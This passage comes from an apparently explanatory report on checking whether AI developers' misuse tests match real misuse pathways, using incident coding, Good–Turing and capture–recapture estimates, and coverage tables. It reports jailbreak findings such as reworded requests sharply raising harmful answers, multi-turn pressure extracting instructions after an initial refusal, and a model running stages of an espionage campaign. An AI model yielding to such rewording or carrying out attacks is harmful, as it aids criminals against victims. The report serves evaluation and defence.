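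Changes in detection can also look like changes in misuse. Guru and colleagues rated 33 per cent of users as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year they studied and 56 per cent in the second. They believe misuse did become riskier, and can point to more requests for help inside networks the users had already entered. But they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

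The same problem affects any judgement of how well safeguards work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* says the most encouraging part of Anthropic's September report is that the company detected and disrupted the attempts it describes. But the report could not have included attempts that Anthropic failed to detect, however many there were.

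An assessor can reduce but not remove this bias by recording how each incident was discovered and comparing the groups. If incidents reported by victims or outside partners fit the list much less often than incidents caught by the developer's own filters, the filters and the list probably miss the same kinds of misuse. This is quite likely when the same team designed both.

### Matching incidents to pathways

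The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect every incident from the chosen sources and dates, merge duplicates, and draw a random sample if there are too many to read.
2. Summarise each incident neutrally: who did it, what they did in what order, what the AI system contributed and what harm followed.
3. Give the summaries and the list to two coders who did not write the list, and don't tell them which pathways the developer tests.
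4. Have each coder work alone, assigning every incident to one or more pathways or to none, and rating its severity.
5. Measure how far the coders agree, and only then let them discuss the differences.
6. Calculate the share of incidents that fit a listed pathway, overall and at each level of severity.

When merging duplicates, the best unit to count is usually the operation, meaning one person or group pursuing one aim. One man in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn to mass-produce fake news, and an assessor who counted accounts would record 29 misusers. Separate companies also publish the same activity under different names. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian espionage group that reached its targets through hotel Wi-Fi, and Microsoft had described the same method in July as CaptiveCrunch.

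The coders should not know which pathways have tests. Many incidents are ambiguous, and a coder who wants the assessment to look good may assign them to tested pathways without realising it. Once the coding is finished, the developer can reveal which pathways it tests and calculate the share of incidents that fall under them.

Coders also need a strict definition of "fit", because almost any incident fits a pathway called "uses AI to deceive people". A reasonable rule is that the incident must match the pathway's type of misuser, main steps and bottleneck step. The rule should allow several pathways for one incident, since OpenAI notes that organised scammers rarely keep to one kind of scam. The Cambodian group in its July report, for example, ran investment, romance, gambling and impersonation schemes. Such an incident should count as a full match only if every scheme is on the list. Coders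 also need a separate label for unclear intent, particularly in biology, where a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can ask the same question.

Suppose two coders each decide that 176 of 200 incidents fit a listed pathway, and that they agree on 180 of the 200. Agreement of 90 per cent sounds high, but each coder said "fits" 88 per cent of the time, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

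κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.79) ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 0.53. Researchers who code texts often aim for about 0.8, so these coders need clearer rules and a new batch of incidents. Until then, the developer should report the share as a range of 83 to 93 per cent, because both coders accepted 166 incidents as fitting and at least one accepted 186.

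After better rules and a discussion, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Severity | Incidents | Fit a listed pathway | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 120 | 114 | 95% |
| Medium | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| High | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| All | 200 | 176 | 88% |

The overall figure of 88 per cent mostly reflects minor incidents. The list does not cover nearly half of the severe ones. With only 20 severe incidents, the true share that the list covers could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent, but even 74 per cent is well below the figure for low-severity incidents.

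Severity ratings need their own rules. For influence operations, investigators use the Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spread beyond the accounts that started it. Anthropic gave the lowest rating to a set of fake grassroots posts in Kenya, and OpenAI gave the second highest to the Russian operation whose staff claimed false credit. For fraud, money lost is an obvious measure. "Unknown" should be a separate rating, because investigators often ban a user before they can learn what happened to the victims. Guru and colleagues allowed for this in their risk scale by adding the scores for the user, the model's contribution and the impact instead of multiplying them, so that an attack with no known victim would not score zero.

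A list can match every recorded observation and still have a serious omission. All 13,873 observations in Guru and colleagues' study fitted a category in the attack catalogue, but the catalogue had no category for what made the highest-risk user so dangerous. That user, a group whose espionage campaign Anthropic had reported in November 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users. Unlike them, the group had Claude carry out one stage after another and decide what to do next, with little human direction. An assessor who checks incidents step by step would mark every step as present and miss the shift of work from people to the AI, so coders should also record anything important about an incident that the pathway doesn't describe.

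### Estimating how often new kinds will appear

The match rate describes incidents already on record. To estimate what is still missing, the coders sort the 200 incidents into kinds, creating a new kind for any that fit no listed pathway. Suppose 18 incidents turn out to be the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published and credited to Alan Turing, is:

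chance that the next incident is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ incidents = 18 ÷ 200 = 9%

This works because a new incident is in much the same position as a recorded one that we set aside, provided it enters the record in the same way as the others. If we set aside each incident in turn and look for another of its kind among the remaining 199, we find none in exactly 18 cases.

"Unseen" here means absent from the incidents, so an unseen kind may still be on the developer's list. In the invented example, 24 of the 200 incidents (12 per cent) fitted no listed pathway, and the developer adds all of those kinds to the list. If 8 of the 18 one-off incidents were among the 24, about 8 in 200 further incidents (4 per cent) should fall outside the extended list. This is usually the more useful number, because it measures the gap that remains after the developer extends the list.

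Neither figure is precise. If 10 other kinds appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a range of roughly 3 to 15 per cent around the 9 per cent estimate. The same counts also give a rough minimum for the number of kinds not yet seen. A formula from ecology squares the number of kinds seen once and divides by twice the number seen twice, which here gives 18² ÷ (2 × 10), or about 16. These 16 or more unseen kinds would together make up about 9 per cent of future incidents, so most of them would be rare.

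Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied these methods from ecology to software testing. He studied fuzzers, programs that look for faults in other software by feeding it many generated inputs. In his analogy, each input is a captured animal, and each new path through the software, or each new error, is a species. A tester can then estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new and decide whether to continue. Böhme checked the estimates by running a widely used fuzzer on six security-critical programs for a combined 8.2 months. The estimation errors were reasonably small and shrank as the number of inputs grew.

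That fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that found something, so its inputs are not independent draws. People who misuse AI also build on what worked, which makes Böhme's result somewhat encouraging. But a fuzzer produces far more inputs than there are recorded cases of misuse, and the estimates were most accurate when the samples were large.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the same ratio to deciding whether to release software. They treat each fault report from a trial user as a draw from the whole population of users. They estimate the chance that a new user will meet an unreported defect by dividing the number of defects reported exactly once by the total number of reports. They show that this ratio is, on average, at least as high as the true chance, because every defect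 reported once raises it, even when no unreported defects remain.

Even if the ratio is high enough on average, it can be too low in an individual sample. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects, the estimate from 25 reports averaged 29.3 per cent, against a true average of 27.7 per cent, but it reached or exceeded the true value in only 53 per cent of samples. With 100 reports, it did so in 89 per cent. A developer with a few dozen incidents therefore shouldn't present the ratio as a worst case.

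Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also require the reports to be genuine encounters, not a curated list with one entry per defect. Published threat reports don't meet this requirement. If a company picks one striking example of each new kind of misuse, nearly every example is the only one of its kind, and the estimate approaches 100 per cent however varied misuse really is. A random sample of all the operations a developer has banned would be much better, but only the developer can draw it. The 832 accounts in the Anthropic study come closer to this than a set of case studies, but the researchers selected accounts they knew enough about to classify. Privacy-preserving summaries of usage logs make the estimate too low if they drop the smallest groups, because the estimate depends on those groups.

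Counting accounts instead of operations would also distort the estimate. If one of the 18 one-off incidents were the Bangladeshi operation and the assessor counted each of its 29 accounts, there would be 17 one-offs in 228 records and the estimate would fall to 7.5 per cent. How finely the coders divide the kinds has a larger effect. If they merged 12 of the one-offs into six pairs, only 6 one-offs would remain and the estimate would fall to 3 per cent. The coders should therefore separate pathways by the rule the developer set when it wrote the list, and should not change that rule after seeing the result.

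The same calculation can be applied to red teaming by treating each successful attack as a draw and each distinct weakness as a kind. If a team made 30 successful attacks and 12 of them exploited a weakness that no other attack had used, about 40 per cent of its next successes should exploit new weaknesses, so it would be too early to stop. The estimate would apply only to that team, with its methods and instructions, and the team could stop finding new weaknesses while the public continued to find them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make a similar point about fuzzers, whose results depend on how a machine generates inputs and not on how people use the software.

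### Estimating how many pathways are missing

Capture–recapture starts from the overlap between two lists of pathways, as in the earlier example with two groups of assessors. The Chapman formula is a version that works better with small numbers. If one team lists 24 pathways, another lists 20, and 12 appear on both, the estimated total is:

(24 + 1) × (20 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 39

Together, the teams have found 32 different pathways (24 + 20 − 12) out of an estimated total of about 39, so about seven are missing. The usual margin of error is about nine either way, so the total could be anything from the 32 already found to about 48. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several inspectors have checked it separately.

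The Chapman estimate gives the number of pathways, but not how often people use them or how much harm they do. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas criticise counts of software defects on similar grounds, because ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. Seven missing pathways could be seven minor variants of fraud, or include one that matters more than the other 38 put together. The Good–Turing estimate is worth reporting alongside the Chapman estimate because it reflects frequency.

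### When the assumptions fail

The Chapman formula relies on the same assumptions as the simpler one, and its estimate can be far too low when the teams have read the same literature, even if they never talk to each other. Suppose there are 60 pathways, and the literature discusses 30 of them. Each team finds 70 per cent of those 30 and 10 per cent of the rest, so each lists 24. On average, 15 will appear on both lists, and the teams will have found 33 in total. The formula estimates that there are 38 pathways, which implies that 5 are missing when the real number is 27.

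Choosing teams with different backgrounds helps. One could consist of the developer's security staff and the other of fraud investigators and people who work with victims, with no shared reading list. Another option is to compare one team's list with the kinds of misuse found in incident records. But if the team thinks mostly of dramatic attacks and the records contain mostly routine crime, the two will overlap little and the estimated total will be too high.

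Threat reports from two companies would work poorly as the two lists, because the companies help each other find cases. Anthropic found the Kenyan posts through a tip from OpenAI, and OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian scam group after a lead from WhatsApp. Shared leads increase the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimated total too low.

Both methods also assume that misuse stays much the same, although misusers change their tactics. A developer can test this assumption by sorting the incidents by date. If 14 of the first 100 are each the only one of their kind, about 14 of the next 100 should be of kinds absent from the first 100. If 30 are, misuse or the way the developer detects it is changing too quickly for the estimate to be reliable. Guru and colleagues' data suggest that change can be gradual in some respects and fast in others. The most common techniques hardly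 changed between the two halves of the year, and the typical user employed 16 in each half. Yet the share of users rated medium risk or higher rose by more than 20 percentage points. An estimate based only on kinds of technique would have missed most of that change.

The hardest case is a rare pathway that could do enormous harm. An attack with a 2 per cent chance of happening each year has a 96 per cent chance of leaving no incident in a two-year record. A pathway with no recorded incidents contributes nothing to the match rate or the Good–Turing estimate. The same is true of a more common pathway that monitoring cannot detect.

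For that reason, a developer should be able to add a pathway to the list because of a recorded incident, but should never remove one because no incident has been recorded. Deleting every entry without a recorded case would remove most routes to mass-casualty weapons while keeping entries such as romance scams. For rare, severe harms, the developer can instead look at foiled plots and at attacks carried out without AI, such as the European terrorist plots that Zhang used to set his spending levels. Those records show which steps stopped past attackers, and specialists can then judge whether an AI system would help with those steps.

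## Matching the tests to the steps of each pathway

Once the developer has added the pathways it found in incident records, it can check which steps its tests cover. For each combination of step and test, it writes a judgement and the reason for it in the coverage table.

The table below covers the invented group of five who impersonate people their victims trust. The three tests are also invented.

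| Step | "Fraud" refusal test: 500 typed requests | Web research task | Email drafting task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a target and learn about them | No: no request asks for research | Yes: the assistant must find a fictional person's employer and relatives on mock websites | No: the task supplies these facts |
| Make contact under a false identity | Partly: 40 requests ask for such messages, but the score records only refusals | No: the task ends with the research | Yes: people rate how believable the first message is |
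| Persuade the target to send money | No: the group uses live speech, and the test uses text | No: nobody contacts the target | No: the exchange ends after one email |
| Collect the money | No: no request concerns payment | No: no payment is involved | No: no payment is involved |

The refusal test has "fraud" in its name and contains 500 requests, but it provides only partial evidence about one step. No test covers persuasion, which is the bottleneck, or collecting the money. Collecting the money currently involves no AI, so the assessor can mark its row "not applicable" for now.

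An assessor can check whether a capability test matches a step by asking whether a much better score would mean that more of these people got past the step. For a safeguard test, the assessor can ask whether more refusals would mean that fewer of them got past it. The cell should record whether the test measures capability or safeguards, which version of the system the testers used, and whether search, filters and other features were on.

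A test's designer will tend to find too many matches, so someone else should fill in the column, and a second person should argue against each "yes". The two can measure their agreement with kappa, as coders do when they match incidents to pathways.

### Why a shared label is not a match

A test and a step can both be about biology or cyber and have little else in common. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, used 3,773 multiple-choice questions to measure hazardous knowledge of biology and chemistry in twelve commercial language models. When the team sorted the questions by content, only 304 concerned a specific hazard. The rest covered general science, including material from Chinese college entrance exams.

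General science is part of what a beginner lacks, so these questions have some relevance. Using only the 304 questions barely changed the ranking of the models and lowered their accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on average. But on the 138 questions closest to practical use, one model scored almost 17 points lower than on the full set. The full set is therefore adequate for comparing models, but it is much weaker evidence that a model knows what a particular step requires. Chemical synthesis had only one knowledge question.

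A label can also make a test look more alarming than it is. Jin and colleagues used 200 open-ended requests to measure how harmful the models' answers were, and the models answered between 77 and 100 per cent of them. The team classified 135 of the requests as general biology or chemical safety. Many of the answers could have been as useful to a student as to someone planning a poisoning, so the high response rate does not by itself show that safeguards failed.

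Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that capability scores leave out whether attackers would adopt a capability and how much damage they would do with it. Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Several studies had found that language models write effective phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in attacks in 2023, following ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A separate count by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, rose until March 2023 and then dropped suddenly. The group attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web addresses.

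From this, Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email is probably not what limits phishing. If so, a test of email writing covers a step in the phishing pathway, but not the bottleneck. The evidence is only suggestive, because the counts stop in 2024 and measure attacks rather than victims. Better emails could have fooled more people without changing the totals. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology.

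Even a test that covers the right step may measure the wrong quality. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2012 argument by Cormac Herley that scammers make their emails suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a test that rewards fluent, convincing emails measures something those scammers don't want.

### Counting the covered pathways

If a developer has a test for at least one step in 9 of its 12 listed pathways, it could report 75 per cent coverage. But if only 3 pathways have a test at the bottleneck step, where AI help could matter most, coverage of that step is 25 per cent. Both figures are correct, and a developer that publishes the first should publish the second beside it.

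The picture changes again when the pathways differ in severity:

| Severity | Pathways | With any test | With a test at the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 12 | 9 | 3 |

To combine the rows, the developer has to decide how much more a severe pathway counts than a minor one. If low, medium and high severity have weights of 1, 2 and 3, the share covered at the bottleneck is:

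(2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 3) ÷ (6 × 1 + 4 × 2 + 2 × 3) = 4 ÷ 20 = 20%

If each level counts ten times as much as the one below, the same tests give 12 ÷ 246, or about 5 per cent.

| Weights for low, medium, high | Coverage by any test | Coverage at the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 1, 2, 3 | 70% | 20% |
| 1, 10, 100 | 55% | 5% |

The steeper weights are often more accurate, since an attack that kills thousands is far more than three times as bad as a small fraud. They also make the total depend on very few cells. One new test at the bottleneck of one high-severity pathway would raise the last figure from 5 to 46 per cent. A reviewer should therefore first check the written reason for matching that test to the bottleneck step.

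A developer should fix and publish its weights, with the reasons for them, before it sees the results. Otherwise it could choose the set that gives the best total. Publishing the weights also lets readers substitute their own. Yu and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that grade severity, but only 14 gave a principled justification for the grades. In their own test of how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, they took a four-level clinical scale and, with experts' help, gave its levels weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so a reader who thinks the third level deserves 0.6 can recalculate the result.

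Assumptions about severity can easily affect a risk estimate more than anything the test measured. For example, Yu and colleagues estimate that copyright violations by a chatbot might cost a medium-sized platform roughly $10,000 a year, assuming average damages of about $32,000 per case. If they had assumed average damages of $2.9 million, towards the top of the range, the estimate would be about 90 times higher for the same test score.

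### What mappings of existing tests have found

Yu and colleagues also classified their 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk each could detect. They found the benchmarks by searching conference papers and preprints for words such as "safety", "bias" and "red teaming". They read them in batches, stopped seeing new patterns after about 160, and continued to 210 to be sure.

They classified each benchmark by whether people in the field know about the risk and whether they understand it. Of the benchmarks, 170 (81 per cent) tested only a known, well-understood risk, usually with prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 searched for new forms of a risk that people already expected. Five tested for problems that are well documented elsewhere in machine learning but that safety tests usually ignore, and two could reveal wholly unforeseen behaviour.

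For scoring, the researchers recorded how each benchmark estimated the chance of a violation and whether it graded the consequences. They found that 79 per cent of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. Two of the researchers first labelled ten benchmarks separately and discussed their differences. The whole team then divided up the full set, and a second person checked each label. They compared labels by discussion, without calculating an agreement statistic such as kappa, and they advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

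The 81 per cent figure suggests that few existing tests could reveal a missing row in a coverage table. It does not measure misuse coverage, because the sample includes benchmarks for fairness and privacy, and most rows do need a test of a known risk. Pass–fail scoring is a problem within a row, because the assessor needs to know how far the system would take someone through the step. Yu and colleagues also found that 143 benchmarks (68 per cent) use single exchanges, so none of those could fill the row in which a romance fraudster keeps up a relationship for weeks.

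The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists capabilities, such as offensive cyber skills, and tendencies, such as discriminatory bias, that developers of the most powerful models should evaluate. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into these categories. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's sorting. In the average benchmark, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

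These zeros cover only six benchmarks, so developers may still test for such abilities in other ways. The six are mostly general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out tests of coding and mathematics. Their survey of developers' documents also found that OpenAI and Anthropic used a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which is not among the six. The study does support the narrower conclusion that good scores on popular public benchmarks cannot replace a risk assessment. Headings such as "offensive cyber capabilities" are also so broad that a question may fit one without matching any step that an attacker finds difficult.

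Lukošiūtė and Swanda mapped their own test in more detail. They wrote 100 prompts asking for specific technical help an intruder might want during an attack, and counted how many fell into each category of MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attack methods. Of these, 23 were about evading defences, and none were about acquiring resources for an attack, getting into a network or moving between computers inside it. The lack of prompts about moving between computers is a notable gap in hindsight, because banned users who sought that kind of help had above-average risk scores in Guru and colleagues' study of Anthropic accounts.

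The gaps mostly reflect what was convenient to test. Lukošiūtė and Swanda explain that they chose techniques for which they could write detailed prompts and grade the answers automatically, and that help with getting into a system depends on the target. Even a row with many prompts can leave most techniques untested. They count 457 techniques for evading defences, so 23 prompts could cover only a small fraction of them.

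Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested three models from 2024 or earlier, which complied with at least 90 per cent of the prompts and answered 33 to 55 per cent correctly. They still rated the risk as moderate, because the models' help speeds up known methods for people who already have some skill but does not let them attack on a much larger scale. They based this rating on their own reasoning about attackers, and it applies to chat assistants of that period, not to systems that carry out attacks with little human direction.

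### Two suites built from pathways

A developer can avoid some of these gaps by choosing the pathways before looking for tests. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, together with databases of past incidents. They selected seven types of attack, including phishing and attacks on previously unknown software flaws, based on how often each type occurs, how much damage it does and how much AI might help. They described each attack as a chain of up to seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

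They studied detailed records of real break-ins to find likely bottlenecks. They then asked ten of Google's security experts to estimate the work and money needed to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10 per cent of the total. Preparing the attack tools was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks, and reconnaissance was one in seven of them.

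This definition of a bottleneck is based on cost, whereas the one in the fraud example is based on failure. The two can give different bottlenecks, because nearly everyone who pays for an expensive step might complete it, while most beginners might fail at a cheap one. The experts also imagined an attacker with the skill of a typical Google security specialist, so their estimates are a better guide to what holds back capable attackers than to what stops novices.

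Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 exercises that matched the bottlenecks. The exercises came from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that develops such tests, and had never been public, so a model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, solved 11 of them. It succeeded in 40 per cent of the exercises on avoiding detection, 30 per cent of those on malicious software, 11 per cent of those on reconnaissance and 6 per cent of those on exploiting software weaknesses. Newer models would do better, but the differences between skills show why the table needs separate columns rather than one "cyber" score.

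Even this suite has gaps. The paper lists bottlenecks for six of its seven attack types, omitting cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants malicious code in someone else's web page. The exercises are also unevenly divided among skills. If each exercise counts under only one skill, the published percentages fit just one split: 16 on exploiting weaknesses, 15 on avoiding detection, 10 on malicious software and 9 on reconnaissance. Reconnaissance would then have the fewest exercises, although it was the second most common bottleneck in the experts' estimates. Finally, the framework is meant to measure how much cheaper AI makes each phase, but the reported figures are success rates, which don't measure that.

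FUSE divides a misuse pathway into three links: the model's knowledge, whether its defences hold, and how usable its answers are when it complies. Jin and colleagues measured knowledge with the multiple-choice questions and usability with the 200 open-ended requests. They tested defences with 298 scenarios in which an automated tester pressed the model over five rounds of conversation. The imagined misuser has a general scientific education but no specialist training or laboratory.

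The framework's published coverage table has 18 topics in biology and chemistry as rows and the three links as columns. Seven topics have tests of all three links. Six have no knowledge questions, and seven have conversations that test the model's defences but no requests that test how harmful its answers would be. The framework also leaves out physical work, so it doesn't test the main obstacle for a beginner who would fail in the laboratory. Publishing such a table is useful because readers can see most of this within a minute or two.

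The results show why a test of one link cannot replace a test of another. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but Claude scored 89.9 out of 100 for defence and DeepSeek 60.2. Much of that gap may come from filtering outside the model. Claude's service returned empty replies in 68 per cent of turns, and these counted as refusals. In the conversations with at least one visible reply, Claude scored 72.8. A column headed "Claude Opus 4" would therefore leave it unclear whether the scores describe the model or the deployed system.

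The scores are better for ranking models than for judging how safe each one is. Three human experts graded a sample of the defence conversations, and their scores averaged 24 points lower than the automated grader's.

### What separate tests miss

Separate tests can show why a model got its result, which a combined score would hide. Jin and colleagues calculate expected harm by multiplying the share of requests a model answers by the average severity of its answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V4-Pro get almost the same result, 69.6 and 69.0. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every request, but its answers were less severe than those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which left about a tenth of requests unanswered. GPT-3.5 Turbo's developer should work on refusals, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's has more to gain from making the answers less usable.

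But results from separate tests can't simply be combined afterwards. If testers try 100 tasks on one pathway, they might find that the safeguards fail on 60 and that the model, with its safeguards removed, gives usable instructions on 70. A misuser needs both to happen on the same task. The overlap could be as small as 30 tasks (60 + 70 − 100) or as large as 60. Multiplying the two rates gives 42 tasks, which is right only if safeguard failures are unrelated to how well the model does on a task. If the developer has put its strongest safeguards on the tasks the model does best, the true figure will be closer to 30.

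The developer can find out by running both tests on the same 100 tasks. FUSE does not allow this comparison for its defence scores, because its conversations and open-ended requests cover different topics. Its results therefore don't show whether a model gives its most harmful answers on the topics where its defences are weakest.

Testing each step separately can make a system look more dangerous than it is, because testers usually start each step with correct materials. In a real attempt, a mistake in the research would spoil the phone call that depends on it. Separate tests can also make a system look safer than it is if they stop after one exchange and record a refusal. In one of the FUSE conversations, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused the opening request but had supplied a complete set of instructions by the fifth round.

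Testing each product separately also misses misuse that combines products. GPT-5.5 had the highest knowledge scores of the twelve models and strong defences, while DeepSeek-V3 had the weakest defences. Someone could learn the background from GPT-5.5 by asking innocent questions, then take the harmful request to DeepSeek-V3.

Finally, a table of steps can easily omit the work of coordinating them, which Claude largely took over for the espionage group in Anthropic's data. The assessor can add a coordination row to each pathway and include at least one test that covers several consecutive steps. Some of the Pattern Labs exercises cover several steps by asking the model to reach a broader goal in a simulated network.

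### Ranking the gaps and filling them

A table for a dozen pathways will probably have more empty cells than the developer can afford to fill. A rough way to rank them is to estimate how much extra harm AI help at the step could cause:

possible extra harm = present harm per year × (plausible multiplier − 1)

The multiplier is the factor by which help at that step would raise the chance of success. For the fraud group, it was 3 for the voice feature and about 1.1 for perfect research. All the figures below are invented.

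| Untested step | Present harm per year | Multiplier | Possible extra harm | Cost of a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion by voice in impersonation fraud | $20 million | 3 | $40 million | $200,000 |
| Research on targets in the same fraud | $20 million | 1.1 | $2 million | $10,000 |
| Moving through a power company's network | $5 million | 4 | $15 million | $50,000 |

The present harm in the last row represents a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $500 million loss. The voice test addresses the most possible harm overall, but the network test addresses more per dollar spent on testing ($300, compared with $200 for each of the others). A developer with $250,000 could afford the voice and network tests and leave the research step for later.

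The inputs correspond to the criteria that Rodriguez and colleagues used to choose their attacks. Frequency and severity determine the present harm, and the likely benefit of AI to attackers determines the multiplier. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest estimating that benefit by considering whether AI would cut attackers' costs, let them reach many more victims at once, reduce the skill they need or help them evade existing defences. The multiplier should also reflect any increase in the number of attempts. Since every input is uncertain, the developer should repeat the ranking with high and low estimates and see which gaps stay near the top.

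Some gaps need only a change to an existing test. For example, the email drafting task could continue through several replies, and a version with speech would cover the fraud group's bottleneck. For specialist steps, the developer can get tests from outside, as Google DeepMind did. When a step is too dangerous or expensive to test directly, the developer can combine a safer substitute task with expert judgement, mark the cell "partly", and explain what the substitute leaves out. If no test is possible before release, the cautious course is to assume that the system can help and choose safeguards accordingly. For example, the developer might launch the voice feature only for customers whose identity it has checked.

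Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that people are bad at predicting which capabilities will become dangerous, and that broad testing can provide early warning of a threat that seemed unlikely, but they argue that limited resources still force researchers to choose. A developer can allow for errors in the ranking by spending perhaps a tenth of its testing budget on steps picked at random from the bottom. If the system is unexpectedly helpful with several of them, the estimates behind the ranking are probably wrong elsewhere too.

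## Judging whether a test resembles real use

A test can address the right step and still give a misleading result if the testers work under different conditions from a misuser. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative beyond the settings tested. An assessor can at least compare the test conditions with those of real misuse. The table lists seven conditions, a common mismatch in each, and its usual effect on the estimated risk.

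| Condition | Common mismatch | Risk usually looks |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Requests announce a criminal purpose | Too low |
| Length of conversation | One request and one reply | Too low |
| Language | English only | Too low, if safeguards are weaker in other languages |
| Tools and files | No web access and none of the misuser's own files | Too low |
| Time and effort | Five attempts, when a misuser would make hundreds | Too low |
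| Account type | A tester's account that the developer won't ban | Too high |
| Version | Safeguards switched off | Too high for the released system |

Any of these effects can be reversed. A practice network with no one defending it, for example, makes an attack look too easy.

### Wording

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests. The most frequent phrases included "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter argue that even minimally skilled misusers rarely state their intentions like this, because it triggers the safeguards. Some do, such as the user who asked ChatGPT fairly openly to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. Across ten models, the average share of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful and usable answer rose from about 4 per cent to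 88 per cent when the wording was less overt. A language model graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a developer that tested only the original wording would have greatly overestimated its safeguards.

Many of the requests are also nearly the same. Golchin and Wetter scored each pair for similarity, with 1 as the maximum. Over 11 per cent of AdvBench's 520 requests scored at least 0.99 with some other request in the set, and over 45 per cent scored at least 0.95. Counting each group of matches at 0.95 as one request leaves at most about 400 distinct requests. At a looser threshold of 0.85, about 11 per cent of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94 per cent of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a collection of maths problems. HarmBench did better, with 16 per cent duplicated at that threshold, compared with 3.5 per cent of its maths sample.

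Repeated requests in a safety test make a system look safer than it is if it refuses them, and less safe than it is if it answers them. Golchin and Wetter conclude that duplication makes safety results too optimistic, which is true only in the first case. In both cases, a set of near-copies provides less information than its size suggests, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

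Kaur also compared the two collections with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset of real chatbot conversations. She measured similarity both by the words used and with a neural network that represents meaning. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the users' queries.

The benchmarks may still resemble misuse despite that gap. Kaur stresses that the queries come from ordinary use, and that a set of attacks could differ greatly from ordinary use but closely resemble real attacks, as its designers intend. Requests about crime are also bound to resemble each other more than they resemble questions about cooking. Comparing the benchmarks with real misuse would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such misuse.

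Developers can identify potential misuse in real conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation immediately after replying. On Claude Fable 5, the system flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier had classified as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. A developer could measure how closely its test prompts resemble the flagged conversations and publish the scores without publishing anyone's messages. The comparison would leave out misuse that both classifiers miss, which probably includes the best-disguised requests.

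### Filters tested on familiar material

Prompt filters can also look better than they are because developers often train and test them on examples from the same public datasets. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained simple classifiers to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones, using about 105,000 examples from 18 datasets. The classifiers used a language model's internal activity while processing each prompt as input.

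In the usual kind of test, one classifier had an AUC of 0.996. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. When Fomin left one whole dataset at a time out of the training and tested the classifier on it, the AUC fell to 0.912. The share of pairs in which the classifier rated the harmless prompt as more suspicious rose from 0.4 to 8.8 per cent. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

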